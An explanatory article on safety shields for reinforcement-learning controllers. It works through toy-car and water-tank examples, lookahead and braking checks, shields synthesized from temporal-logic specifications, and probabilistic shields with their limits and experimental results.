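# Shields and lookahead checks for learned controllers: simulating ahead and overriding an action before a crash

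## How an action is checked before it is taken

A shield sits between a controller and the machine it steers, and blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated safety requirement. Engineers attach shields mostly to learned controllers. A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a trained neural network, that maps the current state of a system to an action, such as a steering angle or a joystick move. Many policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself toward higher reward. This improves average performance but does not guarantee that any single action is safe. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in Communications of the ACM, that remains true even when training includes penalties for unsafe actions.

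At each step, a safeguard separate from the controller checks the proposed action before the system executes it. If the action passes, the system executes it unchanged. If it fails, the safeguard overrides it, and the system executes a different action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to their inputs. In that paper, a solver computes the safe actions in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen. Other safeguards simulate the system a limited number of steps ahead once an action is proposed, and override the action if the simulation shows a crash. Researchers call both kinds "shields".

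A toy car is enough to define all the basic terms, and small enough that a reader can check every number by hand.

### A car and a wall

The car drives straight toward a wall. Two whole numbers make up its state: the gap g, which is the distance left to the wall, and the speed v. The state (9, 4) is a car with a gap of 9 and a speed of 4. At each step the controller picks one of three actions a, which change the speed by -1 (brake), 0 (hold) or +1 (accelerate). The speed never falls below 0. The car then moves by its new speed, and the gap shrinks by the same amount:

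v′ = max(0, v + a)

g′ = g − v′

A negative gap is a crash. A gap of exactly 0 leaves the bumper against the wall, and does not count as one.

These two equations are the model, which is whatever the safeguard uses to predict the next state. In other systems, the model is a game emulator, a table of transitions or a second neural network trained to imitate the real dynamics. The specification is a precise statement of what must never happen, or of how unlikely it must be. For the car, the specification is that the gap is never negative. It doesn't cover where the car is going or how fast it should get there, which the controller handles. A state that itself violates the specification, such as (-1, 1), is called an unsafe state.

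A safeguard for anything with momentum needs to look beyond the next state, because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. The simplest safeguard, which computes only the next state and blocks the action if that state is unsafe, would be close to useless for such a system. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his textbook on motion planning, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but nothing it can do will prevent the collision.

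### Which states are doomed

A state is doomed if it is not yet unsafe but no choice of actions from it is sure to avoid an unsafe state. For the car, an exact formula identifies the doomed states.

Suppose the car brakes at every step from speed v. Its speeds are then v−1, v−2 and so on down to 1, and after that 0. Since the car moves by its new speed each time, the distance it covers before it stands still is

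(v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2.

Braking at every step uses up as little of the gap as possible. After k steps the speed cannot be lower than v−k, whatever the controller did, so a car that keeps braking never moves further than any other car that started from the same state. If braking ends in a crash, so does every other sequence of actions. A state with speed v and gap g ≥ 0 is therefore doomed exactly when g < v(v−1)/2.

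The required gap is 1 at speed 2, 3 at speed 3, 6 at speed 4, 10 at speed 5 and 45 at speed 10. LaValle derives the same pattern in continuous time, where a point mass with a maximum deceleration of 1 needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. The toy car needs v/2 less because it loses a unit of speed before it moves in each step. In both cases, the doomed region grows with the square of the speed.

The states that are neither unsafe nor doomed form the winning region. For the car, these are the states in which g is at least v(v−1)/2. An action is safe if it leads to a state in this region. Every state in the region has at least one safe action, and every safeguard of this kind depends on that property. For example, if a car in the region brakes once, its gap and the gap it needs both fall by v−1, so it stays in the region.

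The name comes from game theory. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the controlled system and its environment, which the system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The definition of a doomed state includes the word "sure" because the environment can make outcomes uncertain. In the running example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone flies across a grid of cells between buildings, and wind may push it diagonally instead of straight ahead. In one cell, the wind could push the drone into a building whichever of its two available moves it makes. The article classes this cell as "dangerous", its word for doomed, because the drone might get through but cannot rule out a collision. The toy car has no wind, so for it "not sure to avoid" and "certain to hit" mean the same thing.

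In some states, a crash is unavoidable whatever the controller does next. LaValle calls the set of these states the region of inevitable collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call them "irrecoverable" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, and give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but cannot stop in time even if it brakes at once.

### Three checks of one proposal

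Suppose the car is at (9, 4), meaning a gap of 9 and a speed of 4. The gap exceeds the required 6, so the state is in the winning region. The controller proposes holding this speed, which would lead to (5, 4).

Check (a) applies the formula to the next state. The outcome for each of the three actions is as follows.

| Action | Next state | Gap needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | (6, 3) | 3 | allowed |
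| Hold | (5, 4) | 6 | forbidden |
| Accelerate | (4, 5) | 10 | forbidden |

Holding speed fails because 5 is less than 6. Only braking is left, so the safeguard overrides the proposal and the car moves to (6, 3).

Check (b) simulates the system instead of using the formula. From the state that the proposed action would produce, it tries rollouts, which are simulated runs of the system under a stated choice of actions. The proposal passes as soon as one rollout stays free of crashes up to the horizon, which is the number of steps that the safeguard looks ahead. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) built a safeguard of this kind in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, using the game console's emulator as the model.

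If the check simulates 2 further steps beyond (5, 4), the best continuation is to brake twice, first to (2, 3) and then to (0, 2). Neither state is a crash, so the check wrongly passes the proposal. If it simulates 3 further steps, continuing to brake leads to (-1, 1), which is a crash, and every other continuation does worse, so the check correctly rejects the proposal.

Check (c) also simulates, but it follows a single course of action. It needs a backup controller, a simple controller that engineers trust to bring the system to a safe condition. Here the safe condition is a car at rest, and the backup controller brakes fully. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, similarly remarks that the manoeuvre for an autonomous car may be to "simply slam the brakes". A state is recoverable if the backup controller reaches the safe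 condition from it within the horizon without passing through an unsafe state. The check simulates the controller's proposal for one step and the backup controller after that, and allows the proposal only if the state after the first step is recoverable. From (5, 4), full braking takes the car through (2, 3) and (0, 2) to (-1, 1). The car hits the wall before it comes to rest, so the proposal fails.

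### What a short horizon does to each check

Checks (b) and (c) can err in opposite directions, and the reason is easiest to see in the code. Each check is a few lines of Python and takes as input the state that the proposed action leads to and the number of further steps to simulate.

```python
def search_passes(gap, speed, steps):
    if gap < 0:
        return False
    if steps == 0:
        return True      # no crash so far
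    next_speeds = (max(speed - 1, 0), speed, speed + 1)
    return any(search_passes(gap - s, s, steps - 1)
               for s in next_speeds)

def braking_passes(gap, speed, steps):
    if gap < 0:
        return False
    if speed == 0:
        return True      # at rest
    if steps == 0:
        return False     # not at rest yet
    s = speed - 1
    return braking_passes(gap - s, s, steps - 1)
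```

When the steps run out, the search returns True because it has found no crash, while the braking check returns False because it has not yet reached a standstill. A horizon that is too short therefore makes the search too lenient and the braking check too strict.

When the search lets the car go from (9, 4) to (5, 4), it makes a false pass, which means the safeguard allows an action that leads to a doomed or unsafe state. From (5, 4), braking leads to (2, 3), where the car would need a gap of 3. Holding leads to (1, 4), and accelerating leads to (0, 5). All three states are doomed. The 2-step search now correctly rejects all three actions, but the last chance to prevent the crash was one step earlier. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the same failure with a robot that looks 2 squares ahead. The robot avoids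 one vat of acid, then steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another.

A designer has to decide in advance what the system does when no safe action is left. The shield of Giacobbe and colleagues falls back on the controller's own choice. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions other fallbacks: a fixed action such as braking or landing, or whichever action is least dangerous. From (5, 4), the toy car crashes whatever it does. It hits the wall on the second step at speed 4 if the controller keeps holding its speed, and on the third step at speed 1 if it brakes fully.

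The braking check errs the other way, refusing safe actions when its horizon is too short. Suppose the car is at (20, 2) and the controller proposes to accelerate. The next state is (17, 3), which needs a gap of 3 and has one of 17. But a car at speed 3 takes 3 steps to stop. If the check simulates only 2 braking steps, the car is still moving at speed 1 at the end of the simulation, so the check refuses the action. This is a needless override, meaning that the safeguard replaces a safe action. With a limit of N braking steps, a car that starts from rest can never exceed speed N, however far away the wall is.

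How far ahead the search must look depends on the car's top speed, V. A car that keeps braking from any speed v up to V moves only during the first v−1 steps, because its speed is 0 in the step after that. If it is going to hit the wall, it does so within those steps. Braking always uses up the least gap, so if the braking car crashes, a car that took any other actions would have crashed by then as well. Searching V−1 steps past the action being checked therefore makes the search exact, meaning that it passes an action if and only if the next state is in the winning region.

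A search of V−2 further steps, one fewer, is too short. If a car has speed V and a gap one unit short of V(V−1)/2, the search ends with the car still moving at a gap of exactly 0, and so passes the state. With V = 4, that state is (5, 4), the false pass above.

The braking check becomes exact at V steps, one more than the search, because it must simulate the car until it stops.

Thomas and colleagues generalize this observation about cars by assuming that there is a number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions leads to a violation within H* steps. For the toy car, H* is V−1. The assumption excludes systems in which a violation is already certain but may take arbitrarily long to occur. No fixed horizon would make the search exact for those systems.

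A longer horizon has two drawbacks. First, it requires more computation. With three actions there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 continuations of 3 further steps, and 19,683 continuations of 9, the number of further steps needed for a car with a top speed of 10. The search usually stops early, at the first continuation without a crash, but it has to rule out all of them to reject an action. (For this car one could try full braking alone, but only because a proof has shown that no other continuation is better.) The braking check simulates one continuation, so its computation grows only in proportion to the horizon. Second, if the model is imperfect, its errors compound as the horizon grows because each prediction becomes the input for the next, as Thomas and colleagues note.

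The braking check also makes some needless overrides however long its horizon, because its backup controller can only brake. In the toy world, that is the best possible backup. On a real road a car can also steer, and LaValle points out that a robot moving in two dimensions may swerve around a small obstacle when it is too late to stop. A check whose backup only brakes would reject such a state, although it is not doomed. The recoverable states are always a subset of the winning region, and how much of the region they fill depends on the quality of the backup and the length of the horizon.

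In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) formally define a safety function that returns 1 for a state and action it has verified as safe and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. The braking check meets this requirement at any horizon, given a correct model and a start from a recoverable state (Bastani proves this). The search meets it only when it looks at least V−1 further steps ahead. One of the two verification methods that Krasowski and colleagues describe looks ahead as the search does, but also requires the simulated run to end inside a set of states already known to be safe. Check (b) lacks this condition, while check (c) supplies it by waiting for the car to stop.

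### Offering a list or replacing a choice

Each check described so far gives a yes-or-no answer about one action. Engineers can use that answer before or after the controller chooses.

In the first arrangement, the safeguard tests every action and gives the controller a list of those that passed, from which the controller picks one. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding, the survey article calls it pre-shielding, and Krasowski and colleagues call it action masking. In the second arrangement, the controller chooses freely, and the safeguard tests only the chosen action and sends the machine a substitute if it fails. This is called post-posed shielding, or post-shielding.

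At (9, 4) the two arrangements produce the same behaviour, because braking is the only safe action. They come apart at (9, 3). Accelerating from there leads to (5, 4) and is unsafe. Holding leads to (6, 3) and braking to (7, 2), and both of these are safe. Suppose that the controller's scores rank accelerating first, holding second and braking last. Given the list "hold, brake", it holds. If it proposes to accelerate and the safeguard has to find a substitute, the outcome depends on how the safeguard picks one, and the literature contains several ways:

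- The basic construction in Alshiekh and colleagues uses an arbitrary safe action that the designers fixed beforehand, which could be either of the two.
- Krasowski and colleagues describe a random draw from the safe actions, and also a failsafe controller, which for the car would brake.
- They distinguish both from action projection, which takes the safe action closest to the one proposed. If closeness is the difference in speed change, that means holding.
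- Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest that the controller submit its whole ranking, so that the shield can take the first safe entry. Again the car holds.

The choice of substitute can affect how the machine behaves over many steps. Take the car at (20, 2) again, with the 2-step braking check and a controller that always proposes to accelerate. The check fails, so the car brakes fully for one step, to (19, 1). Accelerating to (17, 2) now passes, since a car at speed 2 can stop in 2 steps. At the next step accelerating fails again and the car brakes to (16, 1). Its speed keeps alternating between 1 and 2, even though the wall is still far away. If the safeguard had substituted holding speed instead of braking, the speed would have stayed at 2. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly warns that the system may oscillate at the edge of the safe region when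 a post-posed shield intervenes only when the controller is about to take an unsafe action.

Pre-shielding, which gives the controller a list of safe actions, works only if the controller's software accepts such a list. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, versions that accept one exist for several common training methods, but pre-shielding can be hard to add where they do not. Replacing unsafe actions works with a finished controller that nobody intends to retrain, and the controller needs no information about the shield. Pre-shielding also requires checking every action at every step, whereas replacement requires checking the proposed action and does more checks only if that action fails. Krasowski and colleagues add that a failsafe controller is the only feasible substitute in complex, time-critical situations where working out the whole set of safe actions takes too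 long.

### Declarative shields and lookahead code

Check (a) is a declarative shield, a safeguard given as a specification or rule from which a solver or a proof derives the allowed actions. For the car, a one-paragraph proof was enough. A solver would reach the same result by working backward from the crashes. It first marks the unsafe states, then marks every state from which all three actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until a round adds nothing. At speed 4, the first round marks gaps below 3, the second extends this to gaps below 5, and the third to gaps below 6. The fourth adds nothing. The state (5, 4) is marked in the third round, just as the forward search needed 3 further steps to reject it. This backward sweep is also the core of the method for larger systems, which need coarser models and dedicated solvers.

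Checks (b) and (c) are lookahead code, meaning safeguards written as procedures that simulate steps and decide from the result. Neither of the two functions above contains the expression v(v−1)/2 or the number 6. They recompute any result about stopping distances at each step, and only for the car's current state.

A rule or a simulation can either filter a list or veto a single choice, so this distinction is separate from the one between lists and replacements. It also does not determine which actions pass. For a car with a top speed of 4, the rule, the search with 3 further steps and the braking check with 4 agree on every state the car can be in. They differ in when the computation happens and in what a person must read to trust the safeguard. The rule requires reading a specification, a model and a derivation, while the code requires reading a model and a procedure.

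Both use the same model, so an error in it affects both. Suppose the safeguard makes the car brake at (9, 4), but the brakes fail to grip for one step. The car stays at speed 4 and reaches (5, 4), where it is doomed, even though every check was correct for its model. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers everything the real system might do, including its faults. For the toy car, allowing for one failed braking step raises the required gap to v(v−1)/2 + v, because in the worst case the car travels for one step without slowing. At speed 4 the required gap is 10, so the starting state (9, 4) is already doomed under this model, and the safeguard would have had to slow the car earlier.

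## Shields computed in advance from a formal specification

The solver that worked backward from the toy car's crashes needed only the car's two equations. When weather, other vehicles or people also affect a system, each action can lead to several possible next states, and the solver must allow for all of them. Alshiekh and colleagues do this by building their game between system and environment from the specification and a simplified model.

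### From a specification to a game

A worked example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. A learned controller opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to keep the heater's energy use low. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and when it is closed, nothing flows in. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each setting for at least three seconds.

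They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Two of its operators are enough here, G for "at every step" and X for "at the next step".

```
G (level > 0)
G (level < 100)
G ((open and X close) implies (XX close and XXX close))
G ((close and X open) implies (XX open and XXX open))
```

The third line requires a valve that is open now and closed at the next step to stay closed for the two steps after that. All four lines are safety properties, meaning any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank is eventually full" is not a safety property, because however long the tank has stood half empty, it might still fill later.

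A standard translation turns the specification into an automaton, a machine that changes state at each step and stores only what the specification depends on. For the valve, that is the number of seconds the current setting must still hold. Any forbidden step leads to an error state.

The model is a second automaton, which the paper calls an abstraction. It lists which water levels can follow each level under each valve setting. It leaves out the heater, because the specification doesn't mention it, and contains no probabilities. But it must be conservative, meaning that every sequence of levels the real tank can produce must also be possible in the abstraction.

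The two automata define a game. Each position pairs a state of one automaton with a state of the other, which gives 602 positions for the tank. The system moves by setting the valve, and the environment moves by determining how much water flows in and out. The system loses if play reaches an error state.

### Finding the doomed states

Solving the game means finding every position from which the environment can force a loss. The procedure fits into a few lines of Python, where `outcomes(s, a)` is the set of all states that could follow action `a` in state `s`:

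```python
def doomed(states, actions, outcomes, unsafe):
    marked = set(unsafe)
    while True:
        new = {s for s in states - marked
               if all(outcomes(s, a) & marked for a in actions)}
        if not new:
            return marked - unsafe
        marked |= new
```

This is the same sweep as for the toy car, except that an action can now have several outcomes and is ruled out if any of them is marked.

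The tank example can be worked through by hand in whole litres, starting with overflow. Round one marks the states where the level is 98 or higher and the valve must stay open for at least one more second, because 2 more litres would bring the level to at least 100. Round two marks levels 96 and 97 if the valve must stay open for two more seconds. Round three adds nothing. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, the level may be 96 after one second, with two more seconds to go, and that state is marked. At 93 litres, the level after one second is at most 95, which is not marked. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, the limit that Alshiekh and colleagues report.

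The lower limit follows in the same way. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, and the tank can lose 3 litres in that time. The shield therefore keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

Once the sweep has finished, the shield is whatever remains. In each position it lists the actions whose every outcome lies in the winning region. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a solver can find the doomed states in time proportional to the size of the game graph. (The loop above is slower, because it scans all the states again in every round.)

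### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first, which they call correctness, is that as long as the real system behaves in a way the abstraction allows, it never violates the specification and the shield always provides at least one action.

The other property is minimal interference, which holds only relative to the abstraction. The proof shows that for every forbidden action there is some system, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which that action carries a real chance of a violation whatever the controller does afterwards. The actual tank may behave differently. For example, the shield forbids closing the valve at 3 litres, even though this may be harmless if nobody draws hot water in the next three seconds. With a coarse abstraction, many overrides may be unnecessary in the actual tank.

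The most important assumption is that the abstraction is conservative. Suppose a burst pipe pushes 5 litres into the tank in one second, which the abstraction rules out. The construction counts this as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. The game moves to what the paper calls a "paradise state", where the system can no longer lose, whatever it does. The shield therefore stops blocking actions just when the tank is behaving abnormally. An engineer deploying such a shield would want a separate alarm for that state.

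### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings, on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

The best-known example is a simulated car that learns to drive clockwise around a block in a world of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Its controller is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The network takes the car's position and heading as input and chooses among eight headings. It earns a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each counterclockwise step. Crashing into a wall brings a penalty and a restart. The shield's only input is on which side of the car a wall is closer than 60 pixels.

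The solver produced the shield in 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which improved over time but was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

Such a crude input is enough because the margin is wide. A car that turns 7.5 degrees and moves 3 pixels per step needs less than 25 pixels to go from heading straight at a wall to driving parallel to it, not counting its own length. A shield for a faster car or a narrow street would need a finer abstraction.

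The other three settings were as follows:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting walls. One grid, 9 by 9, also had bombs on which the robot could not stay for more than two consecutive steps. The other, 15 by 9, had a moving opponent. The solver took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the robots without a shield ever collected negative rewards.
- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The controller saw only the screen, while the shield read its inputs from the simulator. The submarine never broke either rule with the shield on, and its score was about the same as without it.
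- For the water tank, the solver took less than a second. Controllers with and without the shield reached the best policy, and those with it got there considerably sooner.

These problems are small, and in the grid worlds the abstraction was an exact copy of the environment. The proof predicts no violations, so the experiments mostly confirm that the software works and that solving such games takes little computation. The effect on learning, however, had to be found by experiment.

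### What a fixed shield does to learning

Reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the reward and the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Several learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that an MDP combined with a shield is still an MDP, with some actions removed or redirected, so the convergence proofs still apply.

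This convergence argument has two conditions. The learner must receive the shield's internal state as part of its input, unless the specification is so simple that the environment's current state determines what the shield will do. The shield must also choose substitute actions by a fixed rule or with fixed probabilities. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeats the second condition and also describes shields that relax their limits as the controller improves. The convergence argument does not cover those shields while their limits are changing.

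Convergence also leaves open how quickly the controller learns, which depends partly on where the reward goes after an override. Take the toy car at (9, 4), where the shield replaces holding speed with braking. Braking is what happened, so braking should get the reward, and the survey article recommends exactly that. But what should the learner record for "hold"? Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers:

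- The learner can record a penalty. It then learns that holding is a bad idea here without ever hitting the wall.
- It can give "hold" the same reward as the braking that replaced it. The learner may then come to rate holding highly in front of a wall, because each time it proposed to hold, the car slowed down and all was well.

The shield has to stay on after training whether or not the learner was penalized for unsafe proposals. A penalty discourages such proposals but does not guarantee that the final policy makes none. It can also worsen performance. In the 15 by 9 grid, only the robot that ranked three actions at each step and received no penalties found the optimal path. The robots that received penalties or proposed only one action per step learned worse paths.

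A shield can speed up learning because a crash usually ends the attempt, so a learner that keeps crashing gets little experience of reaching its goal. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, measured this on six grid tasks in which the controller cannot observe its exact state. Their shield keeps track of all the states the robot could be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In a maze of traps, a robot that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it survived for about 47 steps on average and then reached the exit.

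The gain was small in another task, where the robot must reach a door while a faster robot chases it. When the first robot moved at random, it reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it. The shield rarely restricted the robot, and the actions it did forbid would seldom have led to a collision.

Shields can also slow learning. The survey article gives two reasons. A controller that never encounters an unsafe state may generalize less well, and a strict shield may block exploration of the region where the best policy lies.

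Carr and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the shield. They trained controllers with REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, then counted violations over 5,000 episodes, at most one per episode, and averaged the counts over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
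| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The gradual version applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the controller was exposed to the consequences of its bad proposals a few at a time. The result of 5 may be good enough for a task where a collision is merely annoying, but it is still above 0, and no proof guarantees that the controller is safe once the shield has been phased out.

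### Bounding the probability of a crash

A worst-case game cannot represent how rare a fault is. If the toy car's brakes may fail at any step, the environment can make them fail at every step. Any moving car will then crash, however far away the wall is, so no shield exists. Leaving the fault out of the model would produce a shield, but it would not protect against a real danger.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an intermediate approach, in which the model gives the probability of each fault and the shield keeps the risk low. The risk usually covers a limited horizon of h steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Without a limit, an event with a tiny chance at every step eventually happens with probability 1.

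Let m(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It equals 1 if s is itself unsafe. For any other state, m(s, 0) = 0, and for larger h:

r(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h−1), summed over all next states s′

m(s, h) = the smallest r(s, a, h) over all actions a

Here r(s, a, h) is the risk of taking action a now and playing as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a threshold ε. Computing all the values takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

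Suppose the toy car's brakes fail with probability 0.1 at each step, leaving its speed unchanged. At (9, 4), braking leads to (6, 3) if the brakes work and, if they fail, to the doomed state (5, 4), where m is 1. For (6, 3) the recursion gives about 0.037. The risk of braking at (9, 4) is therefore

0.9 × 0.037 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.133.

A horizon of 10 is long enough because by then the car has either stopped or hit the wall. With ε = 0.15, the shield allows braking and forbids the other two actions, which make a crash certain. With ε = 0.1, it forbids all three actions and must use one of the fallbacks for doomed states.

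The survey article tests this on its delivery drone, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. The horizon is 20 steps and the thresholds are 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. Drones with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than those with no shield or a threshold of 0. Without a shield, the drone settled on the shortest and narrowest passage. With a small permitted risk, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls, and at a threshold of 0 it took a longer route around them.

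### The same small risk, again and again

The survey article describes a loophole in this kind of shield. In its example, a controller takes four steps. At each step it can choose action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes a crash with probability 0.1. The specification limits the probability of a crash over the whole run to 0.1, so the controller may take B once.

The shield allows B every time, because at each step it computes the risk of taking B now and playing safely afterwards, which is 0.1 and within the limit. A controller that takes B at all four steps survives with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so it crashes with probability 0.34, more than three times what the specification permits. The risk is this high because nothing forces the controller to play safely after taking B, as the shield's computation assumes it will.

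One repair is to forbid B once the controller has used it. The survey article cautions against this because such shields are hard to compute and restrict the controller for risks it has already survived. Another is to forbid B altogether, but in other systems this can leave the controller with no permitted action. The article accepts the loophole and evaluates each step without counting earlier risks. This is defensible if the threshold only serves to make the controller more or less cautious, but it is a poor choice if somebody has promised a crash probability of at most 0.1 per mission, because the risk from every use of B counts toward that limit, including risks the controller has already survived.

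### Why no shield can have both properties

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for a limit strictly between 0 and 1, some systems have no shield that can keep every controller within the limit without interfering with any safe controller. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does both in the worst-case setting, where the limit is 0.

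The proof needs only five states. From the start, the system moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In either state, the controller can take a safe action or one that is certain to end in disaster. A controller counts as safe if its total risk of disaster is at most 0.5. One that takes the fatal action only in state 1, or only in state 2, has a risk of 0.5 and is therefore safe. One that takes it in both states has a risk of 1, which is over the limit.

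Suppose the coin leads to state 1 and the controller proposes the fatal action. Whether the shield should block it depends on what the controller would have done in state 2, which the shield cannot observe in this run. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe controller, but a shield that allows it in both states fails to stop the reckless controller.

Heck and colleagues then build shields that give up part of one property. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the controller has taken compared with the safest possible play, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1 and uses up the whole allowance. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, bringing the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. This closes the loophole in this example but does not help with the coin toss, because the shield assumes safe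 play on the branch it cannot observe and so allows the fatal action on both.

Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for unobserved branches. It guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it was about as strict as a shield that permits no risk.

Their most useful construction decides in advance which branch gets the allowance. It starts from a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the controller's past proposals. For each one, it checks whether even the worst controller the shield would permit with that proposal added would stay within the limit. If so, the shield allows the proposal from then on. In the coin-toss example, the shield allows the fatal action in whichever state appears first in the log and forbids it in the other. An online version starts without a log and updates the shield between runs. Heck and colleagues also prove that updating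 it during a run would bring the loophole back.

They compared these shields on four small models with three kinds of controller. The table gives results at a limit of 0.2 for a controller that pursues reward and ignores safety. Each cell shows the probability of failure, then the share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed. The step-by-step shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a set margin.

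| Task (failure probability without a shield) | No risk permitted | Step by step | Built online | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management (0.479) | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% | 0.097; 91% |
| Drone, smaller model (0.240) | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone, larger model (0.912) | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

In two of the three tasks, the step-by-step shield allowed every action and exceeded the limit. In the third, it stayed within the limit and was also the most permissive shield. Judging each step separately can therefore work well, but an engineer cannot rely on it.

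In the smaller drone model, the new shields allowed a controller that acted at random the same 72% of choices as the shield that permits no risk. A log of random runs is of little use, probably because such runs seldom repeat themselves.

The extra computation is moderate. The shield that permits no risk handled 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, and the online shield handled 700 to 1,800. Memory use rose from at most about 10 MB to between 40 and 430 MB. In most cases, the shields built from a log neared their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data. All of this assumes that the shield's designer knows every transition probability exactly.

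### When the probabilities are uncertain

Designers usually have to estimate the probabilities from data. If ten trials of a manoeuvre produce no crash, the obvious estimate of the crash probability is 0, and a shield built on that estimate treats the manoeuvre as harmless. However, a standard 95% confidence interval for the probability extends to about 0.31.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with such an interval and compute the risk using the worst values in the intervals. They make the intervals wide enough to have 95% confidence that all of them contain the true probabilities at once. The shield's guarantee then holds with the same confidence.

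They also handle repeated risk with a budget, which starts at the permitted probability of a violation. At each step, the controller chooses an action and proposes a budget for each possible next state. An unsafe state always requires a budget of 1. The shield accepts the choice if the expected budget after the step, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no larger than the current budget. Each next state's budget must also be at least the unavoidable risk of a violation from that state.

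In the four-step example with known probabilities, the starting budget is 0.1. Taking B leads to a crash with probability 0.1, which uses the whole budget (0.1 × 1 = 0.1). The surviving branch then has a budget of 0, so B is unavailable for the rest of the run. Taking A keeps the budget at 0.1, so B remains available later.

The budget also solves the coin-toss problem. Before the toss, the controller must divide its budget of 0.5 between the two states, for instance 1 for state 1 and 0 for state 2. This division fixes in advance where the controller will take its risk, which is information that the shield in the impossibility proof lacked. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove that their shield admits only safe policies and that, under some conditions on the abstraction, the best policy it admits earns little or no less reward than the best safe policy. The proof by Heck and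 colleagues still holds, because it concerns shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. A finished controller that does not assign budgets cannot use the new shield without changes. In the experiments, a simple rule set the budgets by giving each next state its unavoidable risk plus an equal share of what was left.

The tests used six variants of three tasks (managing a media buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and Pacman), with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. At small and moderate sample sizes, shields built on plain estimates often failed to reach the required level of safety, although the controllers they shielded scored well. The robust shields reached it throughout. With few samples, they were overcautious and rewards were low. For one Pacman variant, the intervals were so wide at the smallest sample sizes that no shield existed. With many samples, rewards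 came close to those of a shield built on the true probabilities.

The measured safety is an average over three runs of 15 evaluation episodes each. That is far too few episodes to check a requirement of 95% or 99%, so the assurance depends on the proof. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. The Pacman abstraction has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples for each state requires about 92 million simulated steps per action.

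### Size and the need for a correct abstraction

Every shield in this family requires a solver to go through all the model's states in advance, and the number of states grows quickly. The toy car with gaps from 0 to 1,000 and speeds from 0 to 50 has 51,051 states, which a solver can handle easily. Adding a second car with its own gap and speed raises the total to 2.6 billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

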